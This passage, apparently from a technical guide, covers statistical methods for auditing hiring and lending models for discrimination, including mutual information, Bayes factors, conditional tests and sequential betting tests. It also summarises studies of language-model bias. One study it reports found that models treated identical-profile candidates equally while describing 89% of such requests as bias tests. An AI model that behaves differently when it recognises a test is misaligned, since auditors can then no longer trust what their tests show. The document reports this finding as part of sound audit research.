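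This bound can be loose in an audit. Suppose sex and career breaks are dependent, and so are career breaks and score. CrossCat can represent both relationships only by putting all three columns in one block, even if sex and score are unrelated. The default prior also favors shared blocks, giving any two columns a probability of about 0.60 of sharing one before the software sees the data.

Saad and Mansinghka also estimate how strong the dependence is. For each arrangement, the software simulates records and averages ln[p(a, s) / (p(a) p(s))] over them. The averages from all the arrangements form a posterior distribution, from which the auditor can read the probability that mutual information exceeds a tolerance.

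They demonstrated this on two normally distributed variables with varying covariance. They used the upper bound to detect whether a relationship existed, and the posterior distribution to check whether it exceeded tolerances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 nats. For variables with a standard deviation of 1, these correspond to correlations of about 0.31, 0.43, 0.57 and 0.67. All four tolerances are too lenient for an audit, because with yes-or-no decisions and two groups of equal size, even 0.05 nats allows a 31-percentage-point gap in selection rates when the overall rate is near 50%.

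Their main test used about 320 indicators of health, wealth and development for 200 countries, from the Gapminder database. They compared CrossCat with squared correlation (R², unrelated to the Bayes factor R) and with HSIC, which tests whether records with similar values of one variable also tend to have similar values of another. They corrected both rival methods for testing 51,040 pairs.

| Pair of indicators | R² | CrossCat's bound |
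|---|---|---|
| Personal computers and people affected by earthquakes | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| People affected by floods and population aged 40 to 59 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Inflation and trade balance | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Forest area and value of forest products | 0.21 | 0.83 |

Saad and Mansinghka consider the first two relationships spurious, caused by outliers or too little data, and the last two common sense. HSIC found a large number of relationships, many of which they also call spurious.

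These are judgements about plausibility, since nobody knows which pairs are truly dependent. If the figures are national totals, large countries will tend to have both more computers and more people affected by earthquakes, so the two are associated even though neither causes the other. Auditors are often looking for this kind of indirect association, so a method that fails to detect it could be a liability.

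### Nearest neighbours and the relative belief ratio

Another way to estimate mutual information from scores is to measure how crowded the data are. If an applicant's nearest neighbours are close, the density there is high. For n applicants, let Vᵢ be the size of the region around applicant i that just reaches the k-th nearest neighbour. With k = 3, the entropy is approximately

H ≈ average of ln Vᵢ + ln n − 0.92.

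The auditor estimates the entropy of age, of score and of the two together, then calculates their mutual information as I = H(A) + H(S) − H(A, S). If age and score are dependent, the points cluster in the plane, which lowers the joint entropy and raises the estimate of mutual information.

This requires precise measurements. If many applicants have the same whole-number age and the same rounded score, some distances are zero and their logarithms are infinite. Software can break the ties by adding tiny random amounts, but this doesn't restore the information that the formula needs and that rounding removed.

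Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Saberi (2020), in *A Test for Independence Via Bayesian Nonparametric Estimation of Mutual Information*, turn the single estimate into a posterior distribution. They put a Dirichlet process prior on the unknown joint distribution. In effect, this prior adds a chosen number of imaginary observations, here one, from a distribution in which the variables are independent. For each posterior draw, they sample points mostly from the real data, give them random weights and recalculate the entropies, setting any negative estimate of mutual information to zero.

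Their test compares how probable near-independence is before and after seeing the data:

relative belief ratio = P(I < 0.05 | data) / P(I < 0.05).

They choose the prior so that the denominator is about one half. A ratio above 1 favours independence and a ratio below 1 counts against it, which is the opposite of R in this text. They also report a "strength", the posterior probability of values of I whose ratios are no higher than the one for independence. A low strength means strong evidence against independence if the ratio is below 1, but weak evidence for independence if it is above 1.

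The table gives average ratios for pairs of variables over 1,000 simulated samples of each size.

| True relationship | 20 observations | 30 observations | 50 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal variables | 1.97 | 2.08 | 2.11 |
| Normal, 0.066 nats | 1.59 | 1.53 | 1.45 |
| Normal, 0.143 nats | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Circle | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

The test correctly rejects independence for the stronger normal relationship and the circle. For the weaker relationship, the average ratio stays above 1 even with 50 observations. A conventional test based on nearest neighbours does no better on this relationship, with an average p-value of 0.35.

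A true value of 0.066 nats is hard to distinguish from the 0.05 cut-off in such small samples, but it isn't small for an audit. In a yes-or-no table with equal groups and an overall rate of 50%, it corresponds to a gap of 36 points. The table with rates of 60% and 40% has 0.020 nats, so a test with this cut-off would classify it as nearly independent, and more data would strengthen that conclusion. An auditor would need a much lower cut-off, and far more than 50 records to make use of it.

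### A stable estimate can still be wrong

Kong and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour estimate as one of their measures of fairness. The attribute was age in the Adult income data and the Black share of the population in a dataset on crime in US communities. To check the estimate, they recalculated it on 1,000 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the test data. For three training methods, the estimate's standard deviation was 3% to 14% of its average. They concluded that the estimator was stable and that this supported its use as a fairness measure.

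Low variation across resamples doesn't show that an estimate is close to the truth. If a method always overestimates mutual information by 0.05 nats, it will do so by about the same amount on every resample, and the estimates can still agree closely.

Bootstrapping can add bias here. A resample leaves out about 37% of the original records and repeats many of the others. A repeated record has a neighbour with exactly the same age and score, which looks like very strong dependence. The results by Kong and colleagues fit this explanation. For their own training method on the crime data, the bootstrap average was 0.076 nats with a standard deviation of 0.004, but their main results give 0.022. On the Adult data, the bootstrap average was 0.212 and the main result was 0.175. The two sets of results may come from different trained models, but repeated records would produce a difference in this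 direction.

The permutation baseline is a better check, because any nonzero average after shuffling is bias. The auditor should also try the estimator on simulated scores with a known, modest amount of dependence, because the bias may differ when dependence exists. The posterior draws used by Al-Labadi and colleagues also repeat observed records, so their method needs the same checks.

### Choosing a method

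| Method | Suitable data | Choices that affect the result | Computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pólya tree, two variables | Two numerical variables | Position of the divisions, c | One exact formula | Probability of dependence |
| Pólya tree, two groups | Scores and a category | Position of the divisions, c | One exact formula | Probability that the groups' distributions differ |
| CrossCat | Many columns of any type, with gaps | Priors on blocks and clusters | Sampling of many models, then simulation | Upper bound on the probability of dependence, and a posterior for mutual information |
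| Relative belief ratio | Numerical variables | Prior, k, cut-off for near-independence | Thousands of neighbour searches | Change in belief in near-independence, and a posterior for mutual information |
| Nearest neighbours | Numerical variables without many ties | k | One neighbour search, repeated for each shuffle | One estimate of mutual information |

None of these methods assumes a straight-line relationship, but all assume that records are independent of one another. Only CrossCat accepts incomplete rows directly, and its results can still be misleading if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself.

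When the outputs are scores and there are only a few groups, the two-group Pólya tree is the best starting point. It is quick to calculate, uses the order of the scores and gives exact equality its own prior probability. The auditor should report the result for several values of c, along with each group's selection rate at every cut-off the employer might plausibly use. CrossCat is more useful earlier, when the auditor has a large, incomplete database and wants to know which columns to examine first.

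## Can these statistics separate discrimination from legitimate differences?

The tests so far compare everyone in one group with everyone in another. A gap between the groups may come from a legitimate factor, such as qualifications. If the log records qualifications, an auditor can also apply the same statistics to people who share them. The two logs below each cover 200 applicants for a job that requires a licence.

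| Invited | First log, men | First log, women | Second log, men | Second log, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With licence | 56 of 80 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Without licence | 4 of 20 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| All | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

In the first log, the overall gap disappears when people with the same licence status are compared. In the second log, the earlier example, a gap of 20 points appears only in that comparison.

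### Conditional mutual information

Write Q for the qualification. People with the same value of Q form a stratum. Conditional mutual information is the average of the mutual information within the strata, weighted by their size:

I(A; D | Q) = Σ P(q) × Σ P(a, d | q) × ln[P(a, d | q) / (P(a | q) × P(d | q))].

The outer sum runs over strata, and the inner sum runs over the cells of each stratum's table. The result is zero exactly when decisions and the attribute are independent in every stratum.

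The plug-in estimate is zero for the first log. For the second, it is 0.0210 nats among people with the licence and 0.0229 among the rest, for a weighted average of 0.0218. As before, multiplying the average by 2n gives the G statistic, which *Who Learns Better Bayesian Network Structures* (2018) lists as one of the two most common tests of conditional independence for categorical data. Each stratum adds its own degrees of freedom. Here G is 8.7 with two degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.013.

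### Multiplying the Bayes factors

The corresponding Bayes factor is the product of the Bayes factors for each stratum. With fixed group sizes and uniform priors, R in the first log is 0.22 for people with the licence and 0.25 for the rest, so the product is 0.055. In the second log, the factors are 2.5 and 1.3, so the product is 3.2.

| | Mutual information, overall | R, overall | Mutual information, given licence | R, given licence |
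|---|---|---|---|---|
| First log | 0.0201 | 9.4 | 0 | 0.055 |
| Second log | 0 | 0.18 | 0.0218 | 3.2 |

With even prior odds, taking the licence into account lowers the probability of dependence from 0.90 to 0.05 in the first log and raises it from 0.15 to 0.76 in the second.

Multiplying across strata is valid if the prior treats their selection rates as independent. Research on networks of variables uses the same method. For example, *Learning the Bayesian Network Structure* (2012) writes the probability of the data as a product over every combination of the conditioning variables' values. Assuming independence has two awkward consequences in an audit.

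First, the product compares independence in every stratum with dependence in every stratum. Suppose a model discriminates in only one of ten job categories, and that R is 100 in that category and 0.2 in each of the other nine. The product is about 0.00005, which favours independence by about 20,000 to 1. If the auditor instead gives equal weight to ten hypotheses, each with dependence in a different single category, the average R is about 10, which favours dependence.

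Second, the test assumes that a gap against women in one stratum does not make a gap against women in the next any more probable. This wastes evidence when there are many small strata. Suppose the auditor divides 200 applicants into 20 strata by licence, education and experience, and each stratum has three invitations among five men and two among five women. R is 0.77 in each stratum, and the product is 0.005, which favours independence. Without the division, the same applicants give an R of 9.4, which favours dependence. The mutual-information estimate stays at 0.0201 nats after the division, but the bias formula now gives 20/400, or 0.05 nats, so chance alone would usually produce a larger estimate.

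The classical remedy is the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which sums the differences between observed and expected invitations across strata and tests the total. For the 20 small strata, it gives a p-value of 0.007. The test is weak when strata have gaps in opposite directions, because those gaps cancel in the sum.

### A Bayes factor for one shared gap

A Bayesian test can also pool the strata by assuming that the odds ratio is the same in each one, as Heemann (2021) does in *Bayesian Tests for Conditional Independence in Contingency Tables*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. The odds ratio is the odds of invitation for men divided by the odds for women, and it equals 1 under independence. The Bayes factor compares a model with an odds ratio of 1 to a model in which the ratio can take any value.

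Heemann tested six priors on simulated tables with two strata, generating 10,000 tables for each sample size and strength of association. The "small" association had an odds ratio of about 1.4, or a gap of about 9 percentage points when rates are near 50%. Even with the three best priors, the median Bayes factor favoured independence until the sample reached about 600, and with the worst prior until about 1,100. For small associations, the median at first moved further towards independence as records accumulated, so an auditor monitoring the results could become more confident that there was no association when there was one.

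The table gives results for the Bayesian test with one of the better priors and for the classical test at the 5% level. A Bayes factor above 1 counts as a finding of dependence.

| Records | Small association found, Bayes factor | Small association found, classical test | False alarms, Bayes factor | False alarms, classical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31% | 21% | 12% | 5% |
| 500 | 48% | 43% | 7% | 5% |
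| 1,000 | 70% | 71% | 5% | 5% |

The two tests perform similarly at 1,000 records, so the main obstacle is the amount of data. More troubling for the Bayesian test, two equivalent ways of writing the model, one for the counts and one for the odds, gave nearly identical p-values but different Bayes factors. With the prior in the table, the median Bayes factor for a small association began to favour dependence at 600 records in one version and 900 in the other. Heemann also discarded every table with an empty cell, so the study is of little use for audits with many sparse strata.

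### The Full Bayesian Significance Test

Andrade, Stern and Pereira (2018), in *Bayesian test of significance for conditional independence*, avoid giving exact independence its own prior probability. Their test starts from the posterior distribution of the cell probabilities in each stratum and finds the point with the highest posterior density among those that satisfy independence. The *e-value* is the posterior probability of all points whose density is no higher than that. A low e-value means that most of the posterior lies in places more plausible than any form of independence. It is not the probability of independence, which is zero under this prior. (It is also unrelated to the E-variables used for continuous monitoring.)

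The strata have separate posteriors, so the joint density is the product of their densities. The test depends on the distribution of that product, so multiplying the strata's e-values would give the wrong answer.

Andrade and colleagues tried the test on two simulated datasets of 5,000 records with three strata. Where conditional independence held, the e-values for the three strata were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.11. One numerical method put the combined e-value between 0.59 and 0.72, another gave 0.95, and a large-sample approximation gives about 0.85, so the result depends on the software used. Where independence failed, one method gave a combined value below 0.00000001 and the other gave 0.01, both of which clearly indicate dependence.

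For the second licence log, the same approximation gives an e-value of about 0.19, compared with a classical p-value of 0.013. The e-value is higher because it reflects uncertainty in every cell probability, including the irrelevant share of women in each stratum. An auditor who applied the usual 5% cut-off to e-values would often miss real gaps.

### Condor, a test for rankings

Qualifications such as test scores and years of experience don't divide naturally into strata, and some models rank applicants without accepting or rejecting them. *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) introduces Condor, a frequentist test for this case. Its null hypothesis is that the ranking is independent of the protected attributes given the legitimate ones, and the auditor needs only the ranking and the applicants' records to run it.

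1. Condor measures how similar each pair of people is in legitimate attributes, in protected attributes and in rank.
2. It removes the part of the last two that the legitimate attributes can predict.
3. It calculates the association between what remains, as a score from 0 to 1.
4. It draws new protected attributes for everyone from a model that predicts them from the legitimate ones, recalculates the score, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as high as the real one.

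The last step resembles shuffling the recorded sexes but preserves the relationship between sex and qualifications. If the predictive model is poor, the p-value will be unreliable. The score is not comparable between datasets.

Ferrara and colleagues compared Condor with three other tests, one of which used a nearest-neighbour estimate of conditional mutual information. This mutual-information test did about as well as Condor on fully simulated data. They then built rankings from the COMPAS and Adult data by mixing a merit score with a controlled amount of influence from protected attributes. Condor gave stronger evidence of dependence as that influence grew, but the mutual-information test did not. When random noise replaced the protected attribute, Condor correctly found no dependence, while the other two tests falsely detected it.

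They also combine Condor with an ordinary test of independence to diagnose the cause. If a ranking depends on sex overall but not after conditioning on qualifications, they infer that sex influences it indirectly, through the qualifications. If it depends on sex in both tests, they infer direct influence. They call the remaining combination, independence overall but dependence after conditioning on qualifications, "causally impossible".

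The second licence log has that combination. The proof by Ferrara and colleagues assumes that causal effects never cancel out, but in this log a penalty for being a woman offsets women's greater likelihood of holding the licence. Exact cancellation would rarely happen by chance, but developers can produce it by training a model to satisfy demographic parity. An auditor who finds this pattern should investigate it. The auditor should also be careful about diagnosing direct influence, because a legitimate factor missing from the records would have the same effect.

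### Which factors are legitimate?

All of these tests take the list of legitimate factors as given, and the choice of factors can determine the result. Suppose the courses that prepare people for the licence used to turn women away. A developer and a rejected applicant could then reach opposite conclusions from correct calculations. The developer would say that the model doesn't discriminate, because R given the licence is 0.055 in the first log. The applicant would say that adjusting for the licence hides the discrimination, and that the overall R of 9.4 is the relevant one.

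Leaving out a relevant factor can make a fair model look biased, an error called omitted-variable bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) argues that the opposite error, included-variable bias, is as important but gets far less attention. Its extreme example is a study that adjusts for vocal register, which is nearly a proxy for gender. ZIP code is a harder case because it can be a proxy for race and also provide legitimate information. The paper proposes adjusting for factors only to the extent that they predict the relevant outcome, such as the risk of default.

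That limit is sensible, but it depends on the outcome being measured fairly. If managers rate women's work unfairly, a factor that predicts the ratings may only predict the managers' bias. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) describes a further difficulty in lending, where features that reveal group membership are likely to be critical for predicting creditworthiness when it differs systematically between groups.

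Another objection is that the qualification may itself result from discrimination. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) discusses studies that include only people who have been arrested, although bias may have affected who was arrested. It suggests that researchers can still define and estimate a useful measure of discrimination. An auditor can at least separate the statistical question of whether this model treats licence holders alike from the legal and policy question of whether the licence requirement is fair. The auditor should report results with and without the disputed factor so that others can decide the legal and policy question.

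The choice of measure can matter even when everyone agrees on the exempt factors. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) splits conditional mutual information into a unique part, which the attribute provides by itself, and a synergistic part, which appears only when the attribute and the exempt factors are known together. In the second licence log, sex alone provides no information about the decision, so all 0.0218 nats are synergistic. An audit that counted only the unique part would pass a model that penalises women at both levels of qualification.

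### Changing the attribute and asking again

An auditor who can query the model doesn't have to find comparable people. The auditor can submit each application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, changing only the stated sex or a name that signals it. Any systematic difference is then an effect of that change. Suppose the results for 100 applications are:

| | Woman's version invited | Woman's version rejected |
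|---|---|---|
| Man's version invited | 38 | 22 |
| Man's version rejected | 2 | 38 |

The model invites 60 of the men's versions and 40 of the women's, as in the original example. The usual formula gives an R of 9.4 for these totals, but it treats the 200 versions as unrelated applicants and ignores the similarity within each pair.

A test for pairs uses only the 24 applications whose result changed. If sex makes no difference on average, a change is equally likely to favour either version. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that the number favouring men then follows a binomial distribution with probability one half, which is the basis of McNemar's test. For a Bayesian version, give the share of changes that favour men a uniform prior under dependence. If b of m changes favour men,

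R = 2^m / [(m + 1) × m! / (b! (m − b)!)].

With b = 22 and m = 24, R is about 2,400. If the model were more erratic, with 40 changes favouring men and 20 favouring women, the totals would still be 60 and 40, but R would be only 4.5. Mutual information between the stated sex and the decision depends only on the totals, so it is 0.0201 nats in both cases. To calculate R, the auditor has to keep the pairs together in the log.

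The prior matters here too. *Intrinsic tests for the equality of two correlated proportions* (2007) argues that the default Bayes factor, which puts a Dirichlet prior on the four cells, may favour equality too much, and proposes a different kind of prior. The concern is justified for modest differences. With 15 changes favouring men and 9 favouring women, R is 0.51 under the uniform prior and 0.92 under one that makes equal shares more likely (concentration 5).

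The test for pairs measures net advantage. If decisions differ in 40 pairs, with 20 favouring men and 20 favouring women, the test will support independence, even if sex caused every difference. The auditor can check for this by submitting the same applications twice, unchanged. If the repeated applications always get the same result, sex is affecting individual decisions in both directions.

Paired tests also hold everything else constant, so the earlier model that rejects everyone with a long career break will pass.

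### Audits that change only the name

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether such results depend on how the auditor asks. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that language models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each of hiring, lending and medical triage, they combined 12 profiles with 40 names that signalled race and gender. Depending on the request, the models rated a candidate from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four candidates.

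None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher than White names, about half the difference in the earlier study. The gap in invitations was −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to 0.2), and the overall invitation rate was 56%. The study doesn't calculate Bayes factors, but with a normal prior with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the approximation used earlier gives odds of roughly 15 to 1 in favour of no gap.

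In hiring rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty as large as the earlier study's, but they could not do so in lending or triage rankings. When they planted artificial disparities to check their method, it recovered large ones well (0.48 for a planted 0.50), but its estimates for the two smallest were indistinguishable from zero.

Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic effect. The interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so the study does not establish that order matters more than race. Auditors should still rotate the order in which candidates are listed, because it affected their rank.

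The models always ranked four candidates equally when they had the same profile and different names, but they also did so when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. Auditors therefore cannot learn anything about race from such comparisons. When asked about the purpose of the request, the models described 89% of these comparisons as tests of bias, but only 2% of those in which the candidates' profiles also differed.

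In one extra experiment, changing the wording of the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. But the researchers' schedule had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points.

### How much reliance on a proxy is justified?

In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) change the proxies and leave out the protected attribute. Four language models chose which of two simulated patients to treat first. Some fields always carried information about the patient's risk, while others, the proxies, varied with a hidden group. For each of 99 pairs, Wu and Xiao replaced one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have had in the other group, and measured how much the probability of choosing that patient changed.

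The study compared this change with two references: the rule that generated the risk scores, and a Bayesian regression fitted to the same 80 examples that the language model saw. When the proxies carried no information, the regression's average reliance on them was zero, but the language models' choices still shifted by 21 to 29 percentage points.

The researchers then made the proxies informative in steps, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. Across three of the language models, reliance rose by an average of only 0.05 points for each point it rose in the regression. DeepSeek-V4-Flash shifted by 24 points when the proxies were useless and by 21 when a shift of 23 was justified. An audit that measured only the shift would not have distinguished the unjustified shift from the justified one.

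Part of the excess came from how the fields were displayed. With useless proxies, Qwen3.7-max shifted by 27 points when the values appeared as "level 1" to "level 4", and by 10 when the same categories had arbitrary two-letter codes. The other three models also shifted more with the numbered levels, though for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance. An auditor can easily repeat this check on fields such as income bands and credit tiers.

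Results from real hospital records were mixed. Replacing patients' insurance type and admission source with values typical of the other racial group changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices by only 0.2 points on average. But when the researchers made Medicaid a genuine sign of risk, changing the insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid shifted the choices by 40 points, compared with the 10-point shift justified by the rule.

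When a developer defends a proxy as predictive, auditors can use this method to measure whether the model relies on it more than its predictive value supports. The method requires a trustworthy outcome, which Wu and Xiao had because they generated the risk scores themselves. They also leave open whether a given use of a proxy is lawful or fair. The law might forbid using ZIP code even if a model gives it exactly the weight that the data support.

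## How should an auditor reach a verdict on a deployed model?

To turn a posterior probability into a verdict, an auditor has to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that reporting a violation that doesn't exist would cost $400,000, mostly in needless investigation and lost business, and that missing a real one would cost $100,000. If p is the probability of a violation, the expected cost of reporting one is (1 − p) × $400,000, and the expected cost of clearing the model is p × $100,000. Reporting is cheaper when

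p > cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation),

which is 0.8 here.

An auditor with even prior odds puts the probability of dependence at 0.93 for the log with 60 invitations among 100 men and 40 among 100 women. Reporting the model then has an expected cost of $28,000, against $93,000 for clearing it. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the probability is 0.61, and clearing the model is cheaper ($61,000 against $156,000) even though dependence is more likely than not. Both verdicts still have a high expected cost at 0.61, so if more records cost $10,000 and would nearly settle whether there is dependence, the auditor should collect them first.

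The threshold also depends on what happens after the verdict. A regulator choosing models for closer inspection might lose $10,000 by picking a fair one and $90,000 by overlooking an unfair one. Its threshold would then be 0.1, so it would inspect even the model that invited 50 men and 50 women, where the probability of dependence is 0.21.

### Testing for a gap that matters

Missing a gap of a tenth of a percentage point costs almost nothing, so a verdict should rest on material dependence, meaning dependence larger than a tolerance that the auditor fixed in advance. The auditor can calculate its probability by simulation. For the 60-and-40 log, with a uniform prior:

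1. Draw four numbers from gamma distributions with shapes 61, 41, 41 and 61 (the counts plus one), and divide each by their total. This gives one plausible set of cell probabilities.
2. Calculate the mutual information and the ratio of the two selection rates from that set.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times and count the share of draws beyond the tolerance.

The table uses a tolerance of 0.005 nats, which corresponds to a gap of about 10 points in these logs. It also uses the four-fifths ratio, applied in either direction.

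| Invited men and women | Any dependence | Mutual information above 0.005 | Ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 of 100 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 50 and 50 of 100 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 2,600 and 2,500 of 5,000 | 0.22 | under one in a billion | under one in a billion |
| 252,500 and 250,000 of 500,000 | over 0.99 | under one in a billion | under one in a billion |

In the last two logs, any dependence is immaterial, although the first column differs greatly between them.

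The values in the last two columns are conditional on some dependence existing. An auditor who gives exact independence half the prior probability should multiply each by the value in the first column. For the 60-and-40 log, this gives 0.86 and 0.83, both still above the 0.8 threshold.

For the 60-and-40 log, the four-fifths ratio corresponds to a tolerance of 0.0062 nats of mutual information. The probability that the log's mutual information exceeds this tolerance is 0.89, the same probability that the test on the ratio gives. With two groups, the auditor therefore gains nothing by using mutual information instead of the ratio.

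These probabilities depend on the prior too. Before any data, the uniform prior gives an 80% chance that one group's rate is below four-fifths of the other's. Switching to the narrower prior with concentration 20 lowers the probability for the 60-and-40 log from 0.89 to 0.70.

An auditor can also get the main features of the posterior without simulation. Hutter and Zaffalon (2008), in *Distribution of Mutual Information from Complete and Incomplete Data*, derive formulas for its mean and variance. The mean is approximately

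J + (g − 1)(k − 1) / [2(n + 1)],

where J is the plug-in estimate and both J and n include the prior's imaginary observations. For the 60-and-40 log, the mean is 0.022 nats and the standard deviation 0.014. The mean is higher than the plug-in estimate of 0.020, which is itself too high on average. Uncertainty about the true gap raises the average of its square, so the posterior mean adds a second upward bias to the first. It is 0.0024 nats even for the log with equal selection rates. The probability of exceeding a tolerance is therefore more useful than the mean.

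Zaffalon and Hutter (2014), in *Robust Feature Selection by Mutual Information Distributions*, used this posterior in two rules for choosing a classifier's variables. The first keeps a variable only if its mutual information with the outcome exceeds 0.003 nats with probability 0.95. The second discards a variable only if its mutual information is at or below 0.003 nats with that probability. The 0.003 tolerance can't be reduced to zero under a smooth prior like theirs. On ten datasets, the first rule usually kept fewer variables than a plain cut-off on the estimated mutual information, and prediction was as good or better. On an email dataset with 21,611 words as variables, it kept about 123 on average, while the plain cut-off kept 822.

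An auditor could use both rules, reporting a violation if the log meets the first, clearing the model if the log meets the second, and otherwise calling the result inconclusive. The 60-and-40 log would just meet the first rule, with a probability of 0.96. Zaffalon and Hutter recommend using the first rule alone for classifiers, where discarding a weakly supported variable does little harm. Using it alone in an audit would be a mistake, because clearing every model without strong evidence against it would exempt most small employers.

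### Bayes factors built on the four-fifths rule

Panda, Tristan and colleagues (2019) also replaced exact independence with a tolerance in *Using Bayes Factors to Control for Fairness*, an early attempt to use Bayes factors in fairness auditing. They wanted to monitor systems that rank customers for loan offers, using a version of the four-fifths rule that works in small samples. A lender that chooses one of two applicants, a man and a woman, fails the standard rule even though a single choice is no real evidence of bias.

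Their test treats the men's selection rate as known and compares two hypotheses about the women's rate:

- If the system is fair, the women's rate is equally likely to be anywhere from four-fifths of the men's rate to 100%.
- If it is unfair, the women's rate is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to four-fifths of the men's rate.

Write c for four-fifths of the men's rate, and F for the posterior probability that the women's rate is below c under a uniform prior. The Bayes factor for unfairness is then

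R = [F / (1 − F)] × [(1 − c) / c].

Panda and colleagues estimate R by random sampling, but F is a standard function (the incomplete beta function), so software can calculate R exactly. They reject fairness when R exceeds 100, a level of evidence Jeffreys called decisive. With even prior odds, that cut-off is right if a false accusation is 100 times as bad as a missed violation.

For the 60-and-40 log, c is 0.48, F is 0.944 and R is about 18. The model fails the plain rule but passes this test. With 100 women, the test would reject only if the model invited 36 or fewer. If the model had invited 200 of 500 women, the same 40%, R would be above 6,000.

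Panda and colleagues compared the plain rule with their Bayesian rule at men's selection rates from 40% to 80%. Every system that passed the plain rule also passed the Bayesian one. In the larger samples, systems that failed the plain rule almost always failed the Bayesian one too, except at high selection rates. In the smaller samples, many systems failed the plain rule but passed the Bayesian one, as the researchers intended.

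The test is less suitable when selection is rare. Suppose a lender selects 1% of men and none of 100 women. R is 155, which is supposedly decisive evidence of unfairness. But a lender that selected women at the same 1% rate would choose none of 100 about 37% of the time. R is so high because the fair hypothesis spreads probability over women's rates from 0.8% to 100%, and most of those rates would have produced many selections. This problem could not show up at selection rates of 40% to 80%.

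Treating the men's rate as known is another weakness. In the 60-and-40 log, the men's rate is as uncertain as the women's, and giving it a uniform prior lowers R from 18 to about 9.5. The error is larger when there are few men. If a lender selects three of five men and 200 of 500 women, the formula gives an R above 6,000. But five men are too few to estimate the men's rate precisely, and with uniform priors on both rates, the posterior probability that the women's rate is below four-fifths of the men's is only about 0.65.

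Panda and colleagues tried a version with both rates unknown. They simulated a pool of 400 people, half of them women, with 100 selected. A selection fails the plain rule when fewer than 45 of those selected are women. Their main version rejected below 40, the version with both rates unknown at 23, and a third version, in which the unfair hypothesis allowed any rate, at 12. They prefer the main version because it agrees best with the plain rule. The 12 is puzzling because, if the third version's prior is uniform, its formula crosses R = 100 at about 36 women.

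A second test concerns the order of men and women in each list of people selected. A list of three men and two women has ten possible orders by sex. The fair hypothesis makes all ten equally likely, and the unfair one puts a Dirichlet prior on their probabilities. If five lists all have the same order, R is 50 under a uniform prior. The test does not account for which positions matter. In one simulation, each list had seven men and three women, and no woman ever appeared in the top two places. The test needed 128 lists to find evidence of discrimination. A Bayes factor for the top two places alone would pass 100 after ten lists.

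Panda and colleagues also use the tests to control automatic corrections. When R passes 100, the software changes who is selected for the next list, moving the running selection rates towards the four-fifths ratio while lowering the total score as little as possible. The strength of the correction can rise with the logarithm of R. In their experiments, the most aggressive setting made large, sporadic changes, while milder settings made small, continuous ones.

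R is a poor basis for setting the size of a correction, since two lenders with identical disparities would get different corrections if one handled more applications. The posterior mean of the ratio would be a better basis, with R used only to decide whether to start correcting.

### Looking at the results repeatedly

The thermostat recalculates R after every list, and a regulator with a live feed of decisions could do the same. But repeated testing quickly invalidates an ordinary p-value. If an auditor tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, a fair model has about a 19% chance of being judged unfair.

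Bayes factors are safer when independence fixes every probability, as when years of records establish that the selection rate is 60%. R then averages 1 under independence however long the audit lasts. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, and for 100 it is at most 1%. When the common selection rate is unknown, *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* warns that this guarantee requires a much more stringent condition. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves that some tests with unknown quantities meet that condition, such as those where only the scale of the measurements is unknown. The usual test for a table of counts does not meet it, as the earlier example with one man and one woman showed.

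Stopping early also does no harm in one Bayesian sense. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) simulated experiments with and without a real effect, stopping each as soon as it had at least ten observations and a p-value below 0.1. Among experiments that ended with a given Bayes factor, the ratio of those with a real effect to those without one still closely matched that factor. But this match holds on average over the prior, so it doesn't protect a particular fair developer, and it fails if real gaps are usually smaller than the prior assumes.

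Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, give a test with a firm limit on false alarms. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the model favours one group. Each round reveals the decisions for one man and one woman, coded 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection, and multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ × (man's decision − woman's decision).

The stake λ can depend on earlier rounds but not on the current one. If the selection rates are equal, no strategy can increase the gambler's expected wealth, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The auditor reports unequal treatment when the gambler's wealth reaches $20.

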